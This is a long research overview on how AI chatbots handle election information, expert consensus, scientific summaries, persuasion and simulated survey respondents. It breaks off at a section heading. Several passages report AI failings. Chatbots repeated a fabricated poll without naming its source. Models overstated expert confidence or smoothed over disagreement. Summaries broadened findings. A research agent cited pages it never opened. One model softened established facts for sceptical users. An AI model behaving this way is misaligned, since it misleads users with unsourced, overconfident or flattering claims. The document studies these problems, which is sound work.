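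The US organisation Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to monitor how seven AI platforms answered election questions: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google's AI Mode and the AI summaries in ordinary Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the monitoring covered 63 races for the House, the Senate and governorships that two election forecasters rated as close in July. The researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. The prompts covered likely winners, candidates' policies and backgrounds, controversies and voting rules.

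Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of the 151,872 answers the researchers had collected by October 20 quoted a Wedgewood poll. Those answers covered 15 of the 63 races. They make up about 0.6% of all answers, but many of the questions had nothing to do with polls. Among answers that quoted any poll, the share that quoted a fake one would be a better measure, but the organisation doesn't give it.

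Copilot repeated Wedgewood's figures most often, in 298 answers, followed by ChatGPT with 258, Claude with 147 and Gemini with only 13. Miyazaki and Thompson found that Gemini hardly ever searched for polls, so it had few chances to repeat a fake one. Its low count therefore doesn't show that it checked its sources more carefully.

The platforms never cited Wedgewood's own website. They got its numbers from aggregators, including 270toWin, cited in 481 answers, and RealClearPolling, cited in 261. A user who saw the same result on several of these sites, or got it from several chatbots, might have taken the repetition as confirmation, but every copy came from one firm that had invented the data. The experiments on repeated sources suggest that many people would not have discounted the repetition even if they had known the copies shared a source.

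All 869 answers were replies to the researchers' own prompts. They show how the platforms were answering such questions, but not how many voters saw the figures, believed them or changed their view of a race.

### What the platforms could have checked

The answers rarely applied the usual checks (pollster, dates, sample and sponsor) to Wedgewood's poll. Of 122 answers about races in Georgia, 34 presented the poll as the latest survey and 23 gave its sample size. None of the answers that Innovating for the Public Good reviewed questioned the pollster.

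These checks can catch a careless fake. In August 2026, an entity called Median Strategies released invented polls without saying who ran Median Strategies. PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* reports that the New York Times, RealClearPolitics and FiftyPlusOne kept the polls out of their databases. The Times and FiftyPlusOne noted that basic information was missing, and Median Strategies did not reply when they asked for more.

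The polling firm Wedgewood was better prepared and answered the Times's questions about its pollsters, sampling and funding. In *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (2026), Radcliffe, Morris and Burton describe getting two names from the firm, confirming that one of the people had worked in polling, and reviewing its account of its methods in detail. It isn't unusual for a pollster to leave one firm, start another and pay for a few surveys to build a reputation. Wedgewood also raised money from donors for new polls.

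So a chatbot could have required all four details, received them, and still repeated the fake results, because a firm that invents its results can also invent a sample size. The fraud came to light only after the firm gave FiftyPlusOne its raw data on October 15 and FiftyPlusOne investigated. A chatbot answering a voter's question rarely has such data, and professional vetting had already failed, so it would be harsh to blame the platforms for not detecting the fraud before October 20.

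The chatbots could still have told users that the figure came from a new firm with no track record, since Wedgewood had published nothing before June. They could also have given the result alongside other polls of the same race, if there were any. Checking the dates stops a chatbot from presenting an old poll as current, though it would not have exposed a fake.

Naming the pollster would have helped most after the admission. Decision Desk HQ, another aggregator, removed 17 Wedgewood polls from its averages, and the Times deleted the figures from its stories, but these changes could not correct an answer that a voter had already read. The voter could connect the figure with the news if the answer had said "according to Wedgewood Polls," but would have no reason to doubt a narrow lead attributed only to "a recent poll."

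## Can a chatbot report what experts agree on?

A chatbot can usually report which way most experts lean, but it is less reliable about how strongly they agree, especially where they are divided. It can report a published expert consensus directly if it finds one. Researchers have mostly asked models to answer as experts, which is slightly different from asking how many experts hold each view.

Suppose the resident asks, "Do experts agree that congestion charges cut traffic?" To answer well, the chatbot needs a record of what experts think.

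### How researchers document expert agreement

The most direct way to find out what experts agree on is to survey them, as the first invented city did with its 20 transport experts. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers who study how computers process language and also asked them to guess what their colleagues thought. It focused on controversies where researchers might misjudge their field's views, perhaps because a few voices dominate the discussion. A model trained on that discussion could misreport the field's views for the same reason.

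A standing panel puts new questions to the same experts over many years. The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business runs panels of economists and publishes each member's name, vote, confidence out of 10 and any comments. It also publishes totals that give confident votes more weight. On a question about AI and economic growth, for example, Daron Acemoglu of MIT voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 6.

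In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. After each round, the organisers show them an anonymous summary of the answers and let them revise their own. Opinions tend to converge, so 90% agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than 90% in the first, when nobody had seen the others' answers.

Other researchers count the positions taken in published papers. Specialists may also write an assessment report, in which they review the research and agree on how to state each finding and how sure they are of it.

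The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and separately rates the agreement as low, medium or high. Scientists may agree closely about something few have studied, or disagree about how to interpret a large body of good research. The IPCC then combines the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. *ClimateX* (2023) explains that this level reflects the quantity and quality of the evidence as well as agreement among peers, so "high confidence" doesn't mean that a particular percentage of scientists agree.

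### Which experts, and which question?

In the invented survey, 12 of the 20 transport experts, or 60%, favoured the congestion charge. If the organisers had also invited 20 specialists in town-centre shopping, and 6 of them had been in favour, support would have been 18 out of 40, or 45%. If the organisers had instead asked the original 20 whether the charge would reduce traffic, and 19 had said yes, the figure would have been 95%. A chatbot could present any of these figures as the experts' view.

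Expert forecasts can depend on what the experts were asked to assume. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts expected US economic growth to stay close to its current rate. When asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, they predicted annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. A chatbot that reported the 3.5% forecast without that assumption would make the experts sound much more optimistic about growth than they were.

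The level of agreement also depends on whether people without an opinion are counted. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) analysed Clark Center votes on 885 economic statements. Of all responses, 46.4% were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 17.9% gave no opinion. Leaving out the responses with no opinion raises agreement to 46.4 / 82.1, or 56.5%.

### Models against a panel of economists

Gürdal and Torul then gave the 885 statements to 15 models. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked it to choose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", give a short reason and rate its confidence.

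The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45% (Grok 4.1) and 65% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time. Individual economists chose it 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better than that. The models' errors were usually small. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were within one step of the most common answer on more than 96% of the statements, although one step can be the difference between "agree" and "uncertain".

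The table compares all the answers, leaving out economists who gave no opinion.

| Answer | Economists | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 17.9% | 27.5% |

The models chose "uncertain" half as often as the economists did. Yet they hardly ever chose "strongly agree" (0.1% of answers, against 16% for economists with an opinion). A user could therefore get a definite answer to a question that economists consider open, or a lukewarm answer to one they consider settled. Models differed widely in how often they chose "uncertain". Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it for 33% of the statements, more often than the economists did, while Grok 4.1 chose it for less than 1%.

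Models did worse on statements that divided the economists. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models depend on a clear consensus in their training text. But some of this drop is unavoidable, because if economists split 40/35/25 between three answers, 60% of them miss the most common one. A better test of whether a model reports agreement that doesn't exist would be to ask it what share of economists chose each answer and compare its estimates with the votes. No published study seems to have done this.

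Some models' confidence ratings indicate disagreement among experts better than others'. The models rated their confidence 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence the most on divisive statements. Grok 4.1 averaged 8.4 and barely lowered its confidence when economists disagreed, although it was the least accurate model.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) found a similar loss of disagreement when a model imitated finance chiefs who had rated their optimism from 0 to 100 in a long-running survey. The averages were close, at 58.6 for the model and 60.8 for the executives, but the model's answers varied about 25% less within each quarter. Someone who looked only at the average would have learned the typical view but overestimated how many executives shared it.

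A model may also miss changes in expert opinion that came after its training data ended. Gürdal and Torul found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale for statements published just after its training data ended. Claude 3 Haiku showed no such jump. Both models are old, and neither searched the web. The test also used new statements, so it doesn't show whether a model would keep repeating a position that economists had since abandoned. Researchers could test that with questions the same panel had answered at two times, but no such test seems to have been published.

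### Models against the IPCC

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) removed the confidence labels from 300 statements in recent IPCC reports and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and three college-educated people without climate expertise were right 36% of the time.

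The best model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time. Most models overestimated the IPCC's confidence, especially in statements it had labelled low or medium confidence. Longer reasoning didn't help and tended to make models more overconfident.

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 89.3% of the time. Lacombe and colleagues attribute this to finding relevant evidence, but the IPCC prints the confidence label right after each statement, so the model may simply have found the label. If so, the result is a poor test of whether a model can judge evidence. Finding the label would still help the resident, who only wants to know what experts have concluded, but this works only if someone has published an assessment of the question.

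A user's doubts might also affect the answer. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution while varying how sceptical the user sounded. In single replies about climate change, none of the models responded to scepticism with false balance. Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical.

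That firmness did not carry over to every subject. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker with sceptical users. In longer conversations about climate change, five increasingly sceptical messages led it to state established facts less firmly, though it rebutted myths more firmly. Larger commercial chatbots may behave differently.

### Summaries that go beyond the study

If there is no assessment, a chatbot may summarise individual studies instead, and its summaries can be broader than the studies' findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It checked for three changes: leaving out which people, or how many, a finding applied to, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

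In one study, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary of the study described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A reader would not know that this conclusion came from a single 26-week study, and might take it for settled medical opinion.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries. When Peters and Chin-Yee instructed the model not to introduce inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles, and compared these summaries with ones specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.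 The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

These figures count changes in wording and don't show how many of the broader claims were wrong. "The drug reduces pain" may be justified if many trials support it, even when the abstract says the drug "reduced" pain.

Nobody seems to have repeated the same test on 2026 models, but in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer systems on the harder task of writing research reports from many documents. They measured "smoothing", their term for when a conclusion is stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched for evidence that contradicted or limited it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1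 (no overstatement) to 5.

In each of four sets of questions, at least 22% of every system's conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers treat as materially misleading. The share was 25–27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The exact percentages depend on the scoring model's judgement, but this is the kind of error that matters here. If studies of congestion charges disagree, a chatbot could smooth over the disagreement and tell the resident that the charges work, with a long list of citations that looks like proof of agreement.

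### Counting papers for and against

Some academic search tools count papers for the user. Consensus, a search engine for research papers, introduced a "Consensus Meter" that sorts papers on a yes-or-no question into groups such as "yes", "no" and "possibly", and displays each group's share. If the resident asks such a tool whether congestion charges cut traffic, and it finds ten papers and displays "70% yes", the resident may conclude that 70% of experts think the charges work.

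The tool has counted papers, though, rather than experts' opinions. One research group could have written four of the seven favourable papers, using the same traffic data each time. The count leaves out experts who have studied the charge but published nothing on it. An expert whose own study found no effect may still believe, based on other research, that charges usually reduce traffic. The search engine's ranking also determines which ten papers the tool counts.

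A simple tally can mislead about the evidence as well. Suppose five small studies each find that traffic fell by about 10%, but each is too small to rule out chance. A tool might count all five as "no", while a systematic review could combine their data and find a clear reduction. A tally can also point to a reduction when several weak studies that found one outnumber a large, careful study that found none. Singha Roy and colleagues similarly rejected counting supporting and opposing documents because a count ignores how each document supports or limits a claim.

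A much larger count has some of the same problems. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) had a model process nearly 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance. Physicists still disagree about how some superconductors work at relatively high temperatures. The model scored, from 0 to 5, how strongly each paper supported each of nine possible explanations. It found 5,446 papers that supported at least one explanation, but these supported 1.8 on average, so the papers can't be counted as one vote each.

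The patterns made sense to specialists. They changed little when Cheng and colleagues varied the prompt on a sample of 50 papers, but more between models. Papers about one family of materials, the cuprates, dominated the collection, so the researchers analysed each family separately to avoid mistaking a material's popularity for support for an explanation. Support also shifted after major discoveries, so a running total since 1950 would have given old positions weight long after the field had moved on. Cheng and colleagues warn that an explanation supported by few papers is not necessarily wrong.

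Some papers deserve little weight, and specialists often know which. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that scientists learn to dismiss fringe work through years of contact with colleagues, and that models don't get this knowledge from text. A tool that can't get past a journal's paywall may also have only the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model judged the main result of papers in some fields to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study covered one model and a small set of journals.

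Better tools might assess the quality of papers before counting them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 assessed papers on whether microbes cause cancer, and its multiple-choice answers agreed closely with the consensus of three specialists. But even a tally weighted by quality wouldn't show what share of experts hold a view. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose that literature tools report how much their summaries leave out and whether users can recover it. For a tally, this could include the number of papers the tool found but did not classify.

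### Moving people towards expert positions

When a chatbot has the expert position right, it can be good at persuading people of it. Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, recruited 1,947 people with reservations about climate change or action on it. Some thought climate change had natural causes, for example, while others worried about the cost of climate policies. One group discussed their reservation with a model instructed to address it. A second discussed an unrelated topic, and a third did the same and then read a message about the scientific consensus.

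The conversations about climate change weakened people's conviction in their reservations, while the message that scientists agree had no significant effect on that conviction. Both made people's general attitudes more favourable to climate action, but the conversations had a larger effect, about 35–40% of which remained a month later. The tailored arguments probably account for much of the difference.

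*The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism* summarises research with weaker results. Conversations with ChatGPT also reduced scepticism, but the effects were modest, varied between studies and tended to fade.

Similar conversations have moved people toward the expert view in economics. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among people who weren't warned about bias, agreement with the belief fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34% reversed their view. The experiment had no comparison group that went without such a conversation, so some of the fall may reflect people giving less extreme answers the second time.

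Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. In the group with the strongest warning, the change was 28% smaller and only 22% reversed their view. People who see a chatbot as neutral may therefore be easier to move towards an expert consensus, and presumably also towards a view that the chatbot wrongly presents as the consensus.

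In both the climate and the economics experiments, the researchers chose in advance which way the chatbot would try to persuade people. The economics researchers, for instance, told ChatGPT to persuade people of the consensus view while remaining truthful. The results therefore don't show how often a chatbot correctly identifies the experts' position when a user asks for it.

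## How accurate are simulated survey respondents?

Simulated respondents can come within about two points of a real poll on questions that pollsters ask constantly, such as whether Americans approve of President Donald Trump. On less familiar questions they can be off by more than 10 points, and they are usually less accurate for groups within the population than for the population overall. Simulating more people barely helps, because most of the error comes from the model rather than the sample size.

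Suppose the council in the first invented city wants to know what residents think of a revised congestion charge. A poll would take weeks, but a company offers to question 1,000 simulated residents within a day.

### How to poll people who don't exist

A company running a simulated poll has to choose profiles, write prompts, collect answers, and then weight and tabulate them. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* how they did this for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. They tried to build the best simulated poll they could and named it THESEUS.

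The researchers based their profiles on 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey, so each profile had a real combination of age, sex, race, education, income and location. They added facts about each person's area, such as its median income. The survey doesn't cover political views, so they used statistical models to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. Those models required about 15,000 interviews with real people, which the researchers say would cost $65,000 to $70,000.

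They wrote each profile as a short background interview. One described a Black man in South Carolina, aged 45 to 64, with no education beyond high school and a household income under $25,000. He was an independent, called himself very liberal, hadn't voted in 2024 and got his news from television. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 16 questions as he would, after reasoning about how his politics and background might shape his views.

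A simulated respondent can pick one answer or give a probability for each. THESEUS used probabilities, so one simulated person might be 65% likely to approve of Trump, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely not to know. The prompt also specified how often to expect "don't know", from 2–5% on presidential approval to 18–35% on obscure policies, so any accuracy in those shares would be partly due to the prompt.

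Finally, Morris and colleagues weighted the profiles to match the population, as a pollster would, and added up the answers. The output looks like an ordinary poll, with percentages for the whole country and for each group. They describe such results as "predictions, not measurements of public opinion".

### Demographic personas and digital twins

A demographic persona describes a kind of person, such as a 40-year-old nurse who drives to work, while a digital twin uses detailed data to imitate one real person. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) observe that most published "twins" are either coarse personas based on a few demographic questions or detailed twins based on surveys and interviews that researchers conducted for the purpose. They argue that companies have more use for twins built from data they already hold, such as customer records and loyalty programme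 data.

The public dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) contains answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. The council's equivalent would be a file on each of several hundred residents, with their commuting habits and their views on many other local issues.

Personas are good enough for a poll if they get the overall percentages right. A twin should also give the same answers as the person it imitates. Suppose one neighbour supports the charge, the other opposes it, and their twins do the reverse. The twins' total of 50% support is right even though both twins are wrong.

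Morris and colleagues don't keep to this distinction. They call their simulated people digital twins, although each combines a real person's demographics with political views estimated from other people's interviews.

### The first silicon samples

Simulating survey respondents with language models became popular after Argyle and colleagues published *Out of One, Many* in 2023. *Synthetic respondents*, a set of research notes, credits them with the term "silicon sampling". According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, they wrote descriptions of thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies between 2012 and 2020 and asked a language model how each would vote. The model's answers matched the participants' real votes 90% of the time.

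This accuracy is less impressive if the description includes the person's party. Where nine in ten party supporters vote for their own side, predicting that they all do would also be correct for 90% of them. The model could also have learned from its training text how different groups voted in 2012 and 2016, but not in 2020, because that text ended in 2019.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) raised more serious objections in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt personas based on real participants in the 2016 and 2020 election studies, then answer questions about each persona's feelings towards social and political groups. The simulated answers varied far less than the real ones, and the same prompt gave different results over three months.

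Bisbee and colleagues also found that the simulation got the overall averages right but did not reproduce the links between people's characteristics and their opinions. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) complain in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later researchers have generally cited the work as proof that simulation succeeds, based on those averages. If the council wants to know whether low-paid drivers are behind the opposition to the charge, it needs to know how opinions vary with pay as well as the average opinion.

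### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight, which sells surveys, has published a series of tests of simulated respondents since 2025. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, because cheap simulated respondents would compete with its surveys. But its reports include prompts and question wordings, and university researchers have found many of the same problems.

In the first test, models were given the demographics and party of real survey participants and answered as them. Their estimates of Trump's approval rating and of voting intentions for Congress were off by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model, according to an extract in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The models almost never answered "don't know", which about 3% of people chose. On a new question about whether to limit local zoning rules to let builders put up more homes,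 the simulation was wrong about which answer was most popular. This question is more like the council's than the one about Trump's approval is.

Simulated respondents were less accurate on consumer questions. Morris and Leff, in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, found an average error of 19.8 points, with large overestimates of how many people drink a lot of coffee.

Verasight later invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions for a broader test. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) asked 2,000 American adults these questions and had GPT-5.2 answer as each of them. The mean absolute error over 52 questions was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 on politics to 23.4 on health care. The error was only 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable, a question that divides Americans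 by party. It was 30 points on whether people had received inadequate medical care, which is hard to infer from a profile of someone's age, income and vote.

That average leaves out questions that allowed several answers, because the results were so poor. One of these questions asked which animals people thought they could beat in an unarmed fight, from a house cat to a velociraptor. GPT-5.2 never chose 24 of the 77 options in these questions. People had chosen one of those 24 options 40% of the time.

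THESEUS did much better, with a mean absolute error of 6.6 points over its 16 political questions. The table gives the error for eight of them.

| Question | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 4.1 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
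| Trade-offs in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about US strikes in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The two best results are about as close to the benchmark as a new poll of 1,000 people would be. They are also the least useful, because anyone can look up real polls on both questions. The worst result was about an event that happened after the model's training data ended.

Morris and colleagues conclude that the method works when a person's party largely determines the answer, and does worse when the answer depends on recent news, knowledge of an issue or unsettled preferences. Their explanation fits the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. Deportation is a familiar, partisan issue, yet the error was more than twice as large as on skilled immigration. Someone choosing questions for a simulated poll would have had trouble predicting that order.

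Having the model reason about each profile before answering cut the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers less accurate, because the simulated people all moved towards the national opinion described in the news summary. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference, which Morris and colleagues take as a sign that the two kinds of model make the same errors.

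### A test on elections that had not happened

Morris, Leff and Enns tested GPT-6 Sol by using it to simulate voters in 14 competitive US Senate races. They froze their forecasts five weeks before the November 2026 elections, so the results could not have been in the model's training data. They created 1,000 personas for each state, adjusted them to match the 2024 election result and Pew's figures on party support, and had the model estimate how each would vote.

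Verasight reports the errors in the margin between the two main candidates. If a candidate who gets 54% of the two-party vote was predicted to get 55%, the predicted margin is 10 points instead of 8, so the error in the margin is twice the error in either candidate's share. The report uses the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

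| | Simulated voters | Polling averages on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls were more accurate than the simulation, but by less than the report's "No" suggests. They correctly predicted only one more winner, and 14 races are too few to measure the difference precisely. Much of the gap also came from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. Without each method's average lean, the error is √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 for the polls.

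This is still a favourable case for simulation, because Americans' votes follow party lines closely and the personas were adjusted using real election results and a human survey. The council has no earlier vote on the congestion charge that it could use to adjust its simulated residents.

### Errors within groups

An accurate total can hide large errors within groups. Suppose half of the city's adults own cars, and a real poll finds that 36% of owners and 76% of non-owners support the charge, or 56% overall. A simulation estimates support at 20% among owners and 90% among non-owners, or 55% overall. Its total is off by only 1 point, but its estimates for owners and non-owners are off by 16 and 14 points.

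In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, which also surveys real people, published a test of digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another part of the study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. They also tended to make some answers look nearly universal, which resembles the narrowing of models' own answers.

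Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured the exaggeration using two large surveys, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries. They calculated how much of the variation in answers each demographic trait explained, both for real respondents and for those simulated by four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. Americans' political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers about confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in simulated ones. The exaggeration was at least as large in the larger models as in the smallest.

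Errors like these could lead to bad decisions. Chen and colleagues imagined a team using the simulated answers to decide which group to target. The gaps between groups in the models' answers were two to four times too large, and the team would have targeted the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

THESEUS had the opposite problem with political parties, as its Democrats were not left-leaning enough and its Republicans not right-leaning enough, with mean absolute errors of 13.8 and 11.7 points. Most group differences among the simulated Senate voters were also in the right direction but too small. By contrast, *AI-generated survey data*, another set of research notes, mentions a test in which 99.96% of simulated Democrats and 99.22% of simulated Republicans voted for their party's candidate.

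The way researchers collect the answers may be part of the explanation. If a model must choose one answer for each simulated person, it may choose the most likely answer every time. In the city, that would turn 76% support among non-owners into 100% and 36% among owners into 0%. If the model gives probabilities instead, they may be closer to 50%, such as 60% and 45%. The real gap is 40 points, but the first method gives 100 and the second 15. Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast between the probabilities a model assigns and the percentages it writes.

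The profiles could also be responsible. Morris and colleagues used separate statistical models to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote. If those estimates don't correlate as the traits do in real people, the simulation will contain too many Democrats who voted for Trump, and party differences will shrink before the language model answers any questions.

### A lookup table and a reordered prompt

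Chen and colleagues also tested whether a researcher learns more from simulated people than from a simple table, which listed the most common answer among real people with each combination of demographic traits. In the US survey, the models at best matched the table at predicting individuals' answers. In the international survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the comparison method built from human data.

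The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the table requires real answers to the same question. A model's main advantage is that it can answer new questions, for which no table exists. But THESEUS did worst on new questions, so there is least reason to trust a model's answers to them.

Shor and colleagues tested 18 models against a large survey of US voters and found that the models relied heavily on each person's party. They were much less accurate for voters with less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. This undermines one of the main arguments for simulation, that it could represent groups too small or hard to reach for an ordinary poll.

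They also changed the order of the facts in the prompt, keeping the information and wording the same. This alone could shift estimated public support by 10 points or more. Question order affects human respondents too, but a person's opinion doesn't depend on whether an interviewer wrote down their age before their party. If the council's company got 48% support with one prompt and 60% with another, it would have no obvious reason to prefer either figure, and a client who saw only one would not know about the other.

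### Why more simulated people don't help

A company can simulate 5,000 residents almost as easily as 500, and a bigger sample looks more reliable. For a question with two answers, the expected squared error is

bias² + p(1 − p) / n.

Here n is the number of simulated people, and p is the share who would say "yes" if the company simulated an unlimited number. The bias is the gap between p and the share of real people who would say "yes". Only the second term shrinks as n grows.

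Take a bias of 6.6 points, equal to THESEUS's average error, and let p be 50%. With 500 simulated people, the typical error is

√(0.066² + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.070, or 7.0 points.

With 5,000 respondents, the typical error is √(0.066² + 0.25/5,000) ≈ 0.066, or 6.6 points, which is less than half a point lower than with 500. An unbiased random poll has only the second term, so the same increase would cut its typical error from 2.2 points to 0.7.

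When Morris and colleagues tried this with THESEUS, the average error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The drop was probably even smaller than in the example because THESEUS recorded probabilities, which vary less from one simulated person to the next than yes-or-no answers do.

By the same formula, a simple random sample of 57 real people has a typical error of √(0.25/57), or about 6.6 points. So with this bias, even a million simulated residents would be no more accurate than 57 real ones, if the council could get a properly random sample.

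Repeating the simulation doesn't reveal the bias either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, describes a study by Jahn, Klinke and colleagues on plant-based meat. They ran the same survey in three weekly waves, collecting three samples of real people and 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated results came to match earlier simulated results well, but they didn't come to match people's answers as well.

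Averaging works better for real polls than for simulated ones because different pollsters make partly different mistakes. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* argues that simulated results don't have the same kind of error, so they don't belong in a polling average. Models from different companies have been found to make correlated errors, which supports this argument.

### The case for digital twins

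Better information about each person can improve accuracy. *AI-generated survey data* describes a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues interviewed participants for two hours each and gave a model the full transcripts. Twins built from these interviews answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of Americans' attitudes, with a normalised accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for twins based only on demographics.

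Normalised accuracy allows for people's own inconsistency. If participants repeat 80% of their answers when they retake a survey two weeks later, and their simulated twins match 68% of their answers, the normalised accuracy is 68 / 80 = 0.85. The adjustment is reasonable because no twin can be expected to predict changes that people make at random.

Digital twins built from survey answers have scored about as well. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a relative accuracy of 88% for twins built from the *Twin-2K-500* data. But across 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, it found an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports the conclusion that twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on.

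Twins can be highly accurate even when their answers correlate only weakly with people's real answers. If 85% of residents want safer pavements and every twin says "yes", the twins are 85% accurate, but their answers don't show which residents disagree. Correlation measures how closely the twins' answers follow the differences between people's answers. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins account for about 4% of the variation (0.20² = 0.04).

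Twins may be more useful for predicting the results of experiments. Park's interview-based twins reproduced the same four of five findings as the human participants, and the effect sizes in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98. Five experiments are too few to put much weight on that correlation, but experiments might suit the method because they measure a difference between two conditions, and a bias that affects both equally cancels out.

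Suppose 50% of real residents support the charge when a leaflet mentions clean air, and 44% when it mentions traffic. A simulation that overstates support by 10 points both times gives 60% and 54%, which still gets the 6-point difference between the leaflets right. The difference would be wrong if the bias depended on the leaflet, for example because the model responds more strongly than people do to arguments about clean air.

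Pilot testing relies even less on the simulated answers. *Twin-2K-500* suggests that researchers could use simulated people to find materials likely to have a strong effect before experimenting on real people. Morris and Leff also accept simulation as a possible pilot tool for political questions on well-established topics, when results for groups don't matter much. The council could try ten leaflets on simulated residents and test the best three on real people. A wrong estimate would waste some effort but wouldn't enter the published result. It might, however, lead the council to discard the leaflet that would have worked best.

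Simulated respondents are less suitable for finding faults in a questionnaire. Shor and colleagues cite research in which models favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". A pilot with simulated respondents might therefore reveal problems that real people don't have, and miss the tiredness and confusion that real people feel.

### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

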